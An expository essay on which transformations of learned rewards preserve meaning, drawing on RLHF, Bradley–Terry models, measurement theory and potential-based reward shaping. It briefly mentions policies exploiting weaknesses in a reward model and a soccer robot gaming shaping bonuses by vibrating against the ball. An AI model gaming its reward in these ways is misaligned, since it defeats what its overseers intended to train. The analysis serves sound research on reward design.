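# Which transformations of a learned reward preserve what matters for alignment

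## Learned rewards and the question of when two are the same

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. A reward function produces these rewards by scoring each step of behaviour or, for a language model, each answer to a prompt. A programmer can write down the reward function for a board game, but nobody knows how to do this for most practical tasks. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even a robot putting a peg into a hole using a camera usually needs a reward learned from data. A learned reward, or reward model, is a reward function that an algorithm infers from human evidence. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) name demonstrations, goals and preferences as the main sources of this evidence in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

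Such evidence never settles the numbers completely, because many different reward functions fit the same choices. Some of these differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit, while others would lead to quite different behaviour. Anyone checking a learned reward, comparing it with another or training a system on it needs to know which kind of difference they have. Measurement theory, the study of what numbers represent, addresses the same problem for temperature, length and loudness by identifying which changes to the numbers preserve the facts they represent.

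### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a standard textbook, divides the task into an agent, the learner and decision maker, and an environment, everything else. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ (possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Some tasks have terminal states, where the process stops and the agent receives no further reward.

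A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the environment or the policy may be random, we judge a policy by its expected return, the average of G over all possible outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Ranking all policies by expected return gives the policy ordering. Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but different policy orderings.

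A small problem with two routes shows most of what can happen to a reward. The agent starts in state A. The short route ends the process immediately and gives a reward of 8. The long route gives a reward of 0 on its first step and leads to state B, where one more step ends the process and gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 8 and the long route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy that takes the long route with probability p has expected return 8(1 − p) + 9p = 8 + p. In the policy ordering, a policy therefore ranks higher the more likely it is to take the long route.

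This result depends on the discount. With the same three rewards, the two routes tie at γ = 0.8, and the short one is better below that. Any claim that two rewards rank policies alike is always relative to a particular discount, and often to a particular environment too.

### From pairwise choices to a reward

People find it much easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to score each one consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. One neural network fitted a reward to the answers while another learned a policy that maximised the fitted reward. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human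 time. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

To get from choices to numbers they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that treats each choice as noisy evidence about hidden scores. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, it says that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

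Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For film clips, r is the sum of the rewards along the clip. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

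Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

Language models fit a simpler version of the same scheme. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, one reward covers the entire answer, and there is usually no discounting. Expected return is then the average reward of the answers a model gives.

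Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset of human feedback. One language model, asked about the president of South Africa, answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person giving feedback preferred that answer. The comparison is evidence that the Ramaphosa answer deserves the higher reward, but it gives no evidence about whether the two rewards should be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, because the formula contains only their difference.

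Practitioners handle this freedom by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so the team chose one that gave human-written demonstrations an average score of 0. Christiano and colleagues had earlier rescaled their rewards to zero mean and a constant spread, noting that the rewards' position was "underdetermined by our learning problem".

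The added constant can also differ between prompts. Each training pair compares two answers to the same prompt, so one could add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and subtract 3 from the score of every answer to a legal one without changing any predicted probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt. It recommends judging such a model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than reading its raw scores as absolute values.

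Rescaling the reward, unlike adding a constant to it, changes the predicted choices. Doubling every reward turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2 and raises the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-reward clip from 73% to 88%, which the data can contradict. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) attributes this to the Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the distribution of the noise in people's choices and so leaves only an additive constant free. The unit of reward therefore depends on an assumption about how noisy those choices are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. If people choose one clip over another 88% of the time, the inferred lead is about 2.0 under the plain formula and about 2.5 under the one that allows for random answers.

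### Training a language model on the reward

Once there is a reward model, further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed without restraint this tends to go wrong: as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from the model it started as and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting. Training then maximises

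E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is a fixed reference policy (normally the language model before this stage), and E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's answers of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and large when π often gives answers that π₀ would almost never give. The weight β sets how strongly π is penalized for diverging from π₀. Lambert reports that most implementations still use a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

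The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Take a prompt with two possible answers that are equally likely under π₀, and let one score 1 point more than the other. With β = 1 the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, with β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula makes clear what the penalty does to the meaning of a reward. Without it, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, by however small a margin that answer leads. With it, the size of the margin decides how often each answer appears. A constant added to every answer to one prompt still makes no difference, since it multiplies Z(x) by the same factor as the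 term above it.

### Why raw numerical distance fails

When the true reward is available, as it sometimes is in a benchmark, we can measure how far a learned reward is from it. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows with two short counterexamples that the natural first choice of measure, Euclidean distance, is a poor guide to behaviour. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rewards at each step. Both counterexamples are easy to reproduce in the two-route problem, with R as the original reward and γ kept at 0.9.

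| Reward | Short route | A to B | B to end | Return, short | Return, long | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | long |
| 100 × R | 800 | 0 | 1000 | 800 | 900 | long |
| 0.01 × R | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | long |
| −0.01 × R | −0.08 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.09 | short |

The distance between R and 100 × R is about 1,268, even though both rank all policies, including random ones, in the same order. This is because multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies all expected returns by 100. The distance between 0.01 × R and −0.01 × R is only about 0.26, even though they rank policies in opposite orders, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Raising the 100 and shrinking the 0.01 can make this contrast arbitrarily large.

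Dividing each reward by its overall size before comparing would handle both cases, but not potential shaping. Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later along a path, which changes the rewards at individual steps but not the ordering of policies. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, reject Euclidean distance because it separates rewards that have the same optimal policies. The distances that researchers have proposed since 2020 convert each reward to a standard form before comparing them.

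One can also judge a learned reward without numbers, by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues object that this often takes a lot of resources and can mislead in both directions. A good reward looks bad if training fails for unrelated reasons, and a bad reward can look good. In their example, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C, which the user prefers in that order. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, so the error doesn't show. If the environment then changes so that A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Skalse and colleagues describe a related weakness of held-out test sets. A test set checks the reward only on data like the test data, and optimising a policy moves behaviour away from those data.

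### Harmless for which use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can remain compatible with a source of evidence even when the evidence is unlimited. By their criterion, this ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the evidence lead to the same result in the application at hand. Whether a change to a learned reward is harmless therefore depends on what the reward is used for: ranking policies, training under a penalty, choosing the best of several answers, moving to a new environment, or adding one reward to another.

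Even a simple change to a reward can matter for one use and not for another. Adding a constant that differs from prompt to prompt has no effect on Bradley–Terry training, on the ranking of answers within a prompt or on the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. But if someone pools the answers to a thousand prompts and keeps the hundred with the highest scores, which answers are kept may depend on these constants, which the training comparisons don't determine. *Poolwise* (2026), which studies selection across prompts, shows that such shifts can give the between-prompt share of score variation any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

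Multiplying a reward by 100 has nearly the opposite effects. It doesn't change the policy ordering or the pooled selection, since every score is multiplied by the same factor. But under a KL penalty with β held at 1, the policy that gave the better of two answers 73% of the time now gives it almost always.

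## Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members reported in 1940 without agreeing, mainly because they had different ideas of what measurement is. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been their test case, responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He counted any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement. Kinds of measurement then differ in how far we can change the numbers without losing any of their uses.

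### What the numbers represent

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) puts this idea into mathematical form, as part of what is now called the representational theory of measurement. The theory starts from a set of objects and an observable relation between them, such as one rod being longer than another. A representation theorem gives conditions under which numbers can be assigned to the objects so that one rod is longer than another exactly when its number is larger. A uniqueness theorem identifies the admissible transformations, which are the changes that turn one suitable set of numbers into another.

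*Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) explains the theory with rigid rods. Suppose we have three rods and can only lay them side by side, and we find that b is longer than a and c is longer than b. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent this, but so do 1, 10 and 11, or any other increasing numbers. Now suppose we can also lay rods end to end, and we want addition to represent this. If two copies of a match b, and a and b together match c, then the number for b must be twice the number for a, and the number for c must be three times the number for a. We can still use 1, 2 and 3, or 2.54, 5.08 and 7.62, but not 1, 10 and 11, because we are now free to choose only the unit.

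Some preferences can't be represented by scores. If a person prefers answer a to answer b, b to c, and c to a, we can't score the three answers so that the preferred one in each pair gets the higher score.

### The scale types

A measure's scale type is its class of admissible transformations. Stevens described nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales, and Suppes and Zinnes added several others, including difference and absolute scales.

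| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any that keep different numbers different | numbers on football shirts | these are two different players |
| Ordinal | any that keep the order | hardness of minerals, by which scratches which | topaz is harder than quartz |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | this rise is twice that rise |
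| Difference | add a constant | the year, in calendars with different starting points | the bridge is 30 years older than the road |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | weight | this parcel is twice as heavy as that one |
| Absolute | none | the number of people in a room | there are seven people here |

The fewer transformations a scale allows, the more claims remain meaningful on it. An interval scale allows adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant. A difference scale allows only the addition, so "three more" is meaningful on it but "three times as much" is not. The reverse holds for a ratio scale, which allows only the multiplication. We can turn a difference scale into a ratio scale by replacing each number x with eˣ, since adding a constant to x multiplies eˣ by a constant.

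A handful of scale types covers much of science, and a theorem given by Falmagne and Narens (1983) in *Scales and Meaningfulness of Quantitative Laws* may partly explain why. It covers scales on which we can freely choose the readings at N points, as long as they are in the right order, and these choices determine all the other readings. For a weighing scale, N is 1. For a thermometer, N is 2, because we can choose the readings for two temperatures, such as freezing and boiling, and the rest follow. The theorem shows that N can't be more than 2, and that every such scale is a ratio or interval scale, perhaps with its numbers relabelled.

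Temperature shows how to test a claim. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, compare 80°F with 40°F. The first number is twice the second, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, and the first is six times the second. "Twice as hot" is therefore true on one thermometer and false on the other. A comparison of rises does better. Going from 40°F to 80°F is twice the rise from 40°F to 60°F, and in Celsius the two rises are 22.22 and 11.11 degrees, so the first is still twice the second. The reason is that, if x′ = ax + b,

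(x′ − y′)/(z′ − w′) = (ax − ay)/(az − aw) = (x − y)/(z − w).

In a ratio of differences, the subtraction removes the added constant b and the division removes the multiplier a. A temperature decrease is a difference, so if one decrease is 10% larger than another in Celsius, it is also 10% larger in Fahrenheit: 2.2°C against 2°C is 3.96°F against 3.6°F. Roberts and colleagues are mistaken when they write that one climate policy might achieve a 10% larger temperature decrease than another in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius.

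### The argument for meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if every admissible transformation leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. A meaningful statement can still be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example "my weight is 1000 times what it was a year ago", which is false in every unit. The case for the definition has three steps:

1. The numbers stand for relations that we can observe between things.
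2. These relations fix the numbers only up to a class of admissible transformations.
3. If a claim is true for one admissible choice of numbers and false for another, the relations don't settle it. It reports the choice of numbers rather than a fact about the things.

Suppes and Zinnes support the last step with a thought experiment. If the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius weren't arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could determine which was right, but the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

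The test applies to whole statements, so we can't permit or forbid an operation such as addition outright. If three days have temperatures 1, 2 and 2 on an interval scale, the first two add up to more than the third, but they no longer do if we move the zero so that the temperatures become 0, 1 and 1. We also add temperatures to find that January was warmer on average than February, but that claim stays true because any admissible change affects both averages in the same way.

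When a statement involves several scales, Roberts and colleagues require it to keep the same truth value under admissible transformations applied to each scale independently. Suppose one person weighs 60 kg and is 180 cm tall, and another weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall. Both pairs of numbers add up to 240. If we switch to pounds and keep the centimetres, the totals become about 312 and 324, so "their totals are equal" fails the test. If both scales were difference scales, the statement would pass, because transforming either scale would add the same constant to both totals.

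We therefore need to know which numbers share a scale. Falmagne and Narens contrast two laws. Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges, and any change of unit applies to both charges. Bloch's law, which relates the brightness of a flash to its duration, lets us change the units of light and time separately. Two scores that one reward model gives to answers to the same prompt share a scale, as the two charges do. If the scores come from two separately trained models, we can usually rescale each one separately, as with brightness and duration.

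### Objections and replies

Stevens concluded that, strictly speaking, researchers shouldn't average ordinal data, though he gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, describes a nearly 80-year controversy over whether a scale's type restricts which statistics researchers may use.

In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord published the best-known attack on the idea that a measurement's scale type limits which statistics can be applied to it. In his story, a professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers and finds that such low ones are very unlikely to have come up by chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers can't be averaged, and the statistician replies that the calculation doesn't depend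 on what the numbers represent.

The statistician is right, but his point is consistent with the argument for meaningfulness. The freshmen were complaining about the numbers the machine had given them, so they needed a claim about those particular numbers. It would have been a mistake to conclude that they had less of some quality that the numbers measured. Hand makes the same distinction between calculating a statistic, which we can do with any numbers, and interpreting it. A test on arbitrary labels can be statistically valid, but its conclusions apply only to those labels.

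Hand also describes theories of measurement that don't begin with relations between things. One is the operational theory, which defines a measurement as "any precisely specified operation that yields a number" and the quantity as whatever that operation measures. Suppose we number ten reference rocks from 1 to 10 by hardness, and give each new rock the number of the softest reference rock that can scratch it. The average hardness of a pile of rocks is meaningless on the representational theory, because only the order of the numbers represents anything, but on the operational theory it is a legitimate statistic that others can reproduce with the same ten rocks. The procedure gives each rock exactly one number, so there are no alternative numbers under which a claim might be false, and the question of meaningfulness doesn't arise.

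For a learned reward, I think the right reply is to separate two sorts of claim.

"This model gives this answer a score of 3.2" is an operational report, which anyone with a copy of the model can check. "People like this answer twice as much as that one" is a claim about people. A score from one model can't establish that claim if other numbers that fit the same choices equally well would make it false. Hand similarly distinguishes representational measurement, which is used to understand how something works, from operational measurement, which is used to predict.

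The classical theory, which Hand's survey also describes, holds that a quantity such as temperature has real ratios, which we discover by measuring. Someone could take the same view of human preferences and treat reward scores as imperfect measurements of them. They would still need evidence connecting the scores to the real preferences, and choices that fit several incompatible sets of scores don't provide it.

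Other critics point to scales that fit none of Stevens's types. Suppose a person prefers one answer to another only if it scores higher by a noticeable margin, say 1. If the person prefers c to both a and b but can't choose between a and b, we can score a, b and c as 0, 0.5 and 2, or as 0, 0 and 2. No transformation turns the second set into the first, because it would have to turn 0 into both 0 and 0.5. Roberts and colleagues accept that the definition of meaningfulness needs modifying for such cases. One repair is to ask whether a claim holds for every acceptable set of numbers, whether or not a transformation connects them.

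Limited data cause a similar problem. Suppes and Zinnes consider three objects with the numbers 1, 1.5 and 3, where we know only the order of the numbers and of the gaps between them. If we hold the first two numbers fixed, the third could be anything above 2. With twenty or more reasonably spaced objects, the numbers can usually vary much less, and the scale is almost an interval scale.

In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi argues that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, based on what researchers believe about their scales. *Against Prohibition*, by the same author, uses a Bayesian analysis to work out when averages of ordinal scores can support comparisons between groups. Rizza (2025) replies that several recent critics, including Larroulet Philippi, have detached measurement theory from the scientific work that gives it its purpose.

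The coarseness of the scale types matters less if we test claims directly. Hand describes a clinical trial that graded patients' symptoms as none, mild, moderate or severe. We can set "none" to 0 and "severe" to 1, and try every pair of values in between for "mild" and "moderate". A finding that holds for all of these pairs doesn't depend on the numbers we chose. If we have reason to rule out some pairs, the finding only has to hold for the rest.

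Surviving every admissible transformation may also not be enough to make a claim meaningful. On an ordinal scale, the average of grades 1 and 2 stays below the average of grades 2 and 3 under any order-preserving change of the numbers, although averaging grades corresponds to nothing we can observe. Suppes and Zinnes concede that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Falmagne and Narens call invariance "an ill-understood but important and useful concept", and apply their own definition to whole families of formulas rather than to single statements. Luce, Narens and others have proposed further definitions. The dispute is mostly about claims that pass the invariance test. Researchers agree much more widely that failing it counts against a claim, and such failures are enough to show that some comparisons between rewards depend on the choice of numbers.

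### Which relation a reward represents

A list of scores has no scale type by itself. Suppes and Zinnes stress that we also need to know which observed relation the numbers represent and how they represent it. Hand gives an example with rods. We can combine two rods by putting them at right angles, instead of end to end, and taking the third side of the triangle as their combination. For addition to represent this combination, each rod's number must be the square of its usual length. Rods of length 3, 4 and 5 get the numbers 9, 16 and 25, and 9 + 16 = 25.

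Something similar happens with pairwise choices, the data from which many reward models learn. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 12 times in 13, or about 92%. The odds are 3 to 1, 4 to 1 and 12 to 1, and 3 × 4 = 12. Frequencies have to multiply in this way for the Bradley–Terry model to fit them exactly. Suppes and Zinnes prove that several formulas then fit equally well and lead to different types of scale. Four of them give these scores:

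| Probability of choosing a over b | Scores of A, B and C | Changes that keep the fit | Scale type |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)), with v positive | 12, 4, 1 | multiply by a positive constant | ratio |
| σ(r(a) − r(b)) | 2.48, 1.39, 0 | add a constant | difference |
| (v(a) + k) / (v(a) + v(b) + 2k), for some positive k | 11, 3, 0 (with k = 1) | multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, adjusting k | interval |
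| v(a)ᵏ / (v(a)ᵏ + v(b)ᵏ), for some positive k | 3.46, 2, 1 (with k = 2) | multiply by a positive constant and raise to a positive power, adjusting k | log-interval |

The second row uses the usual formula for reward models. In that row the gap between A and B (1.10) is smaller than the gap between B and C (1.39), but in the first row it is larger (8 against 3). Even the ranking of policies can change. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C averages 1.24 in the second row, which is worse than the 1.39 from always answering B, but it averages 6.5 in the first row, which is better than B's 4. The choices between single answers fit both sets of scores perfectly, so we can't use them to tell which policy people would prefer. We would need another kind of evidence, such as choices between gambles, or an assumption in its place.

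Suppes and Zinnes see no objective reason to prefer one of these formulas except ease of calculation, though they think an extra parameter such as k needs a good psychological justification. They reach a similar result for the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic function. The scores form a difference scale if we fix the amount of noise in people's choices, and an interval scale if we don't, because then we can double all the scores and the noise without changing any predicted choice.

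For a language model, the usual formula gives a separate difference scale for each prompt, because the added constant can differ between prompts. If answers to two different prompts have the same score, a prompt-dependent shift can give them different new scores, so the shift isn't a transformation of the score alone. This is another reason to test claims against every acceptable set of scores.

If the numbers instead represent a ranking of policies, a different class of changes is admissible. In the two-route example, the rewards were 8 for the short route and 0 followed by 10 for the long one. Changing the long route's rewards to 9 followed by 0 keeps the returns at 8 and 9, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. This change is an example of potential shaping. It doesn't preserve even the order of the individual rewards, so none of the scale types in Stevens's list describes it.

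A reward can also represent the behaviour that training on it produces. If training without a penalty finds the best policy, and one answer to each prompt has the highest score, that policy shows us only which answer it is. We could reorder all the others without changing it. The exact solution under a KL penalty contains more information, because for any two answers a and b to the same prompt

r(a) − r(b) = β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

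If we know β, the two policies determine every difference between rewards for the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards are on a difference scale. If we don't know β, doubling both the rewards and β gives the same policy, so the unit is arbitrary again. Changes to the reward that preserve the exact solution may still affect what a policy learns in practice.

### Proposals for a measurement theory of AI

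Alexander and Pedersen apply these ideas to AI more generally in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies when we can convert agents from one formal version of reinforcement learning to another without changing which agent does better. In one example, two versions are identical except that one allows any whole number as a reward and the other allows only even numbers. Doubling or halving all the rewards converts one into the other. They also define stricter conversions that preserve ratios, such as one agent being "at least twice as intelligent" as another. Doubling the rewards preserves these ratios, but adding a constant to the totals would not. If we add 1 to totals of 2 and 1, they become 3 and 2, and the first is no longer twice the second.

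*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) assigns scale types to some common AI measurements. Leaderboard rank is ordinal. A capability score from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, would be interval. Training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales. Perrier calls establishing the right type for harder cases "a major theoretical challenge", partly because one system may be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, so there is no single order to represent.

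Perrier suggests that every claim about a measurement should state four things: the objects and relations it concerns, the number system, the rule that assigns the numbers, and the transformations that preserve their meaning. Perrier doesn't apply this list to reward models, but it is easy to do so. For a model trained on pairwise choices with the usual formula, the objects are answers, and the relation is how often people choose one over another for the same prompt. The number system is the real numbers, the rule is the model's score, and the transformations that preserve meaning add a constant to the scores for each prompt. If someone uses the same scores to represent a ranking of policies, the objects and relations change, so the transformations that preserve meaning must change too.

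## Potential shaping and rewards that rank all policies alike

If a reward's numbers represent a ranking of policies, we can change them in any way that preserves the ranking. Researchers first looked for such changes because they wanted to add rewards that guide learning, a practice called reward shaping, without changing which behaviour is best. For example, a robot rewarded only for scoring in soccer will rarely score at first, so we might add a small reward for getting the ball. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot that "vibrates" against the ball without ever trying to score, because the rewards for touching the ball add up to more than the reward for a goal.

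### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) solved this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Then add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem shows that R′ has the same best policies as R whatever potentials we choose, and that no other kind of added reward is sure to preserve the best policies unless we know more about the task.

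To prove the first half, we add up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting them like any other reward. Over three steps they come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the process never stops, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the ordering of all policies and the difference in return between any two.

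In the two-route example, the short route pays 8, the long route pays 0 and then 10, and γ is 0.9. Let the potentials be 5 at A, 20 at B and 0 at the end. The rewards become:

- short route: 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 3
- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13
- B to the end: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10

The short route now has a return of 3 and the long route has a return of 13 + 0.9 × (−10) = 4. Both have fallen by 5, the potential of A, so the gap is still 1. A policy that takes the long route with probability p has a return of 3 + p instead of 8 + p. The potential of B does not affect these returns, although it has changed the reward for the last step of the long route from the highest to the lowest. If the reward represents only a ranking of policies, "leaving B is the worst step" is not meaningful.

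The soccer robot can't exploit a bonus of this form. Suppose touching the ball has potential 10, being away from it has potential 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving to the ball earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving away one step later earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 after discounting, so the round trip earns nothing.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shaping can reward an agent for going in circles. If every state has potential −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, each step gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and an agent that circles forever receives a discounted total of 10. This does no harm, because every other policy also receives 10.

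When a language model's whole answer counts as a single action, the process ends after one step. Shaping then subtracts Φ(x) from the score of every answer to prompt x, so it is equivalent to a prompt-dependent shift.

### What goes wrong at the end of an episode

When the process stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. It is zero if the final state has potential 0, as in the calculation above. If the final state instead has potential 20, the short route returns 8 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 21. The last step of the long route gives 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 8, so the long route returns 13 + 0.9 × 8 = 20.2. The short route is now better because it reaches the final state a step earlier, so discounting reduces that state's potential less.

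*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires a potential of zero in every terminal state, though other values sometimes work. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* requires only that the leftover term not depend on the agent's actions. Even when it does, the ranking may stay the same. For example, with a terminal potential of 5, the gap between the routes shrinks from 1 to 0.55 but keeps its sign.

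The problem arises only because the sum of shaping rewards stops when the agent reaches the end state. Suppose the end state has a potential of 20, and the agent stays there forever while shaping continues. Each further step then earns 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. The discounted sum of these rewards is −20, which exactly cancels the potential the agent collected on arrival.

Training often stops episodes at a fixed length, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that the final state then depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original return. Suppose we cut every episode in the two-route example after one step, with the end's potential back at 0. Under the original reward, the short route collects 8 and the long route, cut off at B, collects 0. Under the shaped reward,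 the short route collects 3 and the long route collects 13. Most of that 13 comes from the potential of B, which is never subtracted because the episode ends before the agent leaves B.

We can fix this by treating the potential of the last state as 0 whenever an episode stops. The long route's return is then 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, against 3 for the short one, which restores the original gap of 8. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this fix to a 2017 paper by Grześ, but also shows that in a task that rewards only reaching a goal, it gives all episodes that miss the goal the same shaped return, however close they came. The method in the 2023 paper keeps nonzero potentials at the end, so the return still reflects how close an episode came, but the guarantee no longer holds.

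### Why no other bonus is safe

The second half of the theorem applies when someone must choose a bonus without knowing what task it will be used in. To see why only shaping works, we can suppose that an arbitrary bonus adds f₁ to the short route, f₂ to the step from A to B, and f₃ to the step from B to the end. This raises the short route's return by f₁ and the long route's return by f₂ + γf₃.

If these two amounts are equal, the bonus is potential shaping, with Φ(A) = −f₁, Φ(B) = −f₃ and a potential of 0 at the end. If they differ, the bonus reverses the order of the routes for some original reward. For example, adding 2 to the short route alone changes the returns from 8 and 9 to 10 and 9. A smaller difference between the two amounts also reverses the order when the original returns are closer together.

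Someone who doesn't know the dynamics can't rule out a pair of routes like this through any two states. A safe bonus must therefore satisfy f₁ = f₂ + γf₃ for all such pairs, which means it must have the potential form. It also can't favour one action over another that leads to the same next state, since the two might be equally good without the bonus.

This is a worst-case result. A bonus that isn't potential shaping can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, adding 0.5 to the short route raises its return to 8.5, still below the long route's 9. But we can't be sure that such a bonus will be harmless before we know the task. Ng and colleagues write that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies" unless we make further assumptions.

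Even when the dynamics are unknown, a bonus other than shaping can be safe for a particular reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) give an example in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. Taking action a₁ in state s₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and everything else gives 0. Swapping the 1 and the 0.5 produces a second reward that can't be reached from the first by any combination of shaping and scaling, yet the two rank all policies alike under any dynamics. This is because a policy's return under either reward is the discounted number of times it takes a₁ in s₁, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every policy. The theorem's claim that shaping is necessary therefore depends on our not knowing the original reward either.

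### Moving reward among next states

If we do know the dynamics, we can make another kind of change. Successor redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping its expected value. Skalse and colleagues, who introduced it as S′-redistribution, define it by the condition

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a,

where E is the average over the next state S′.

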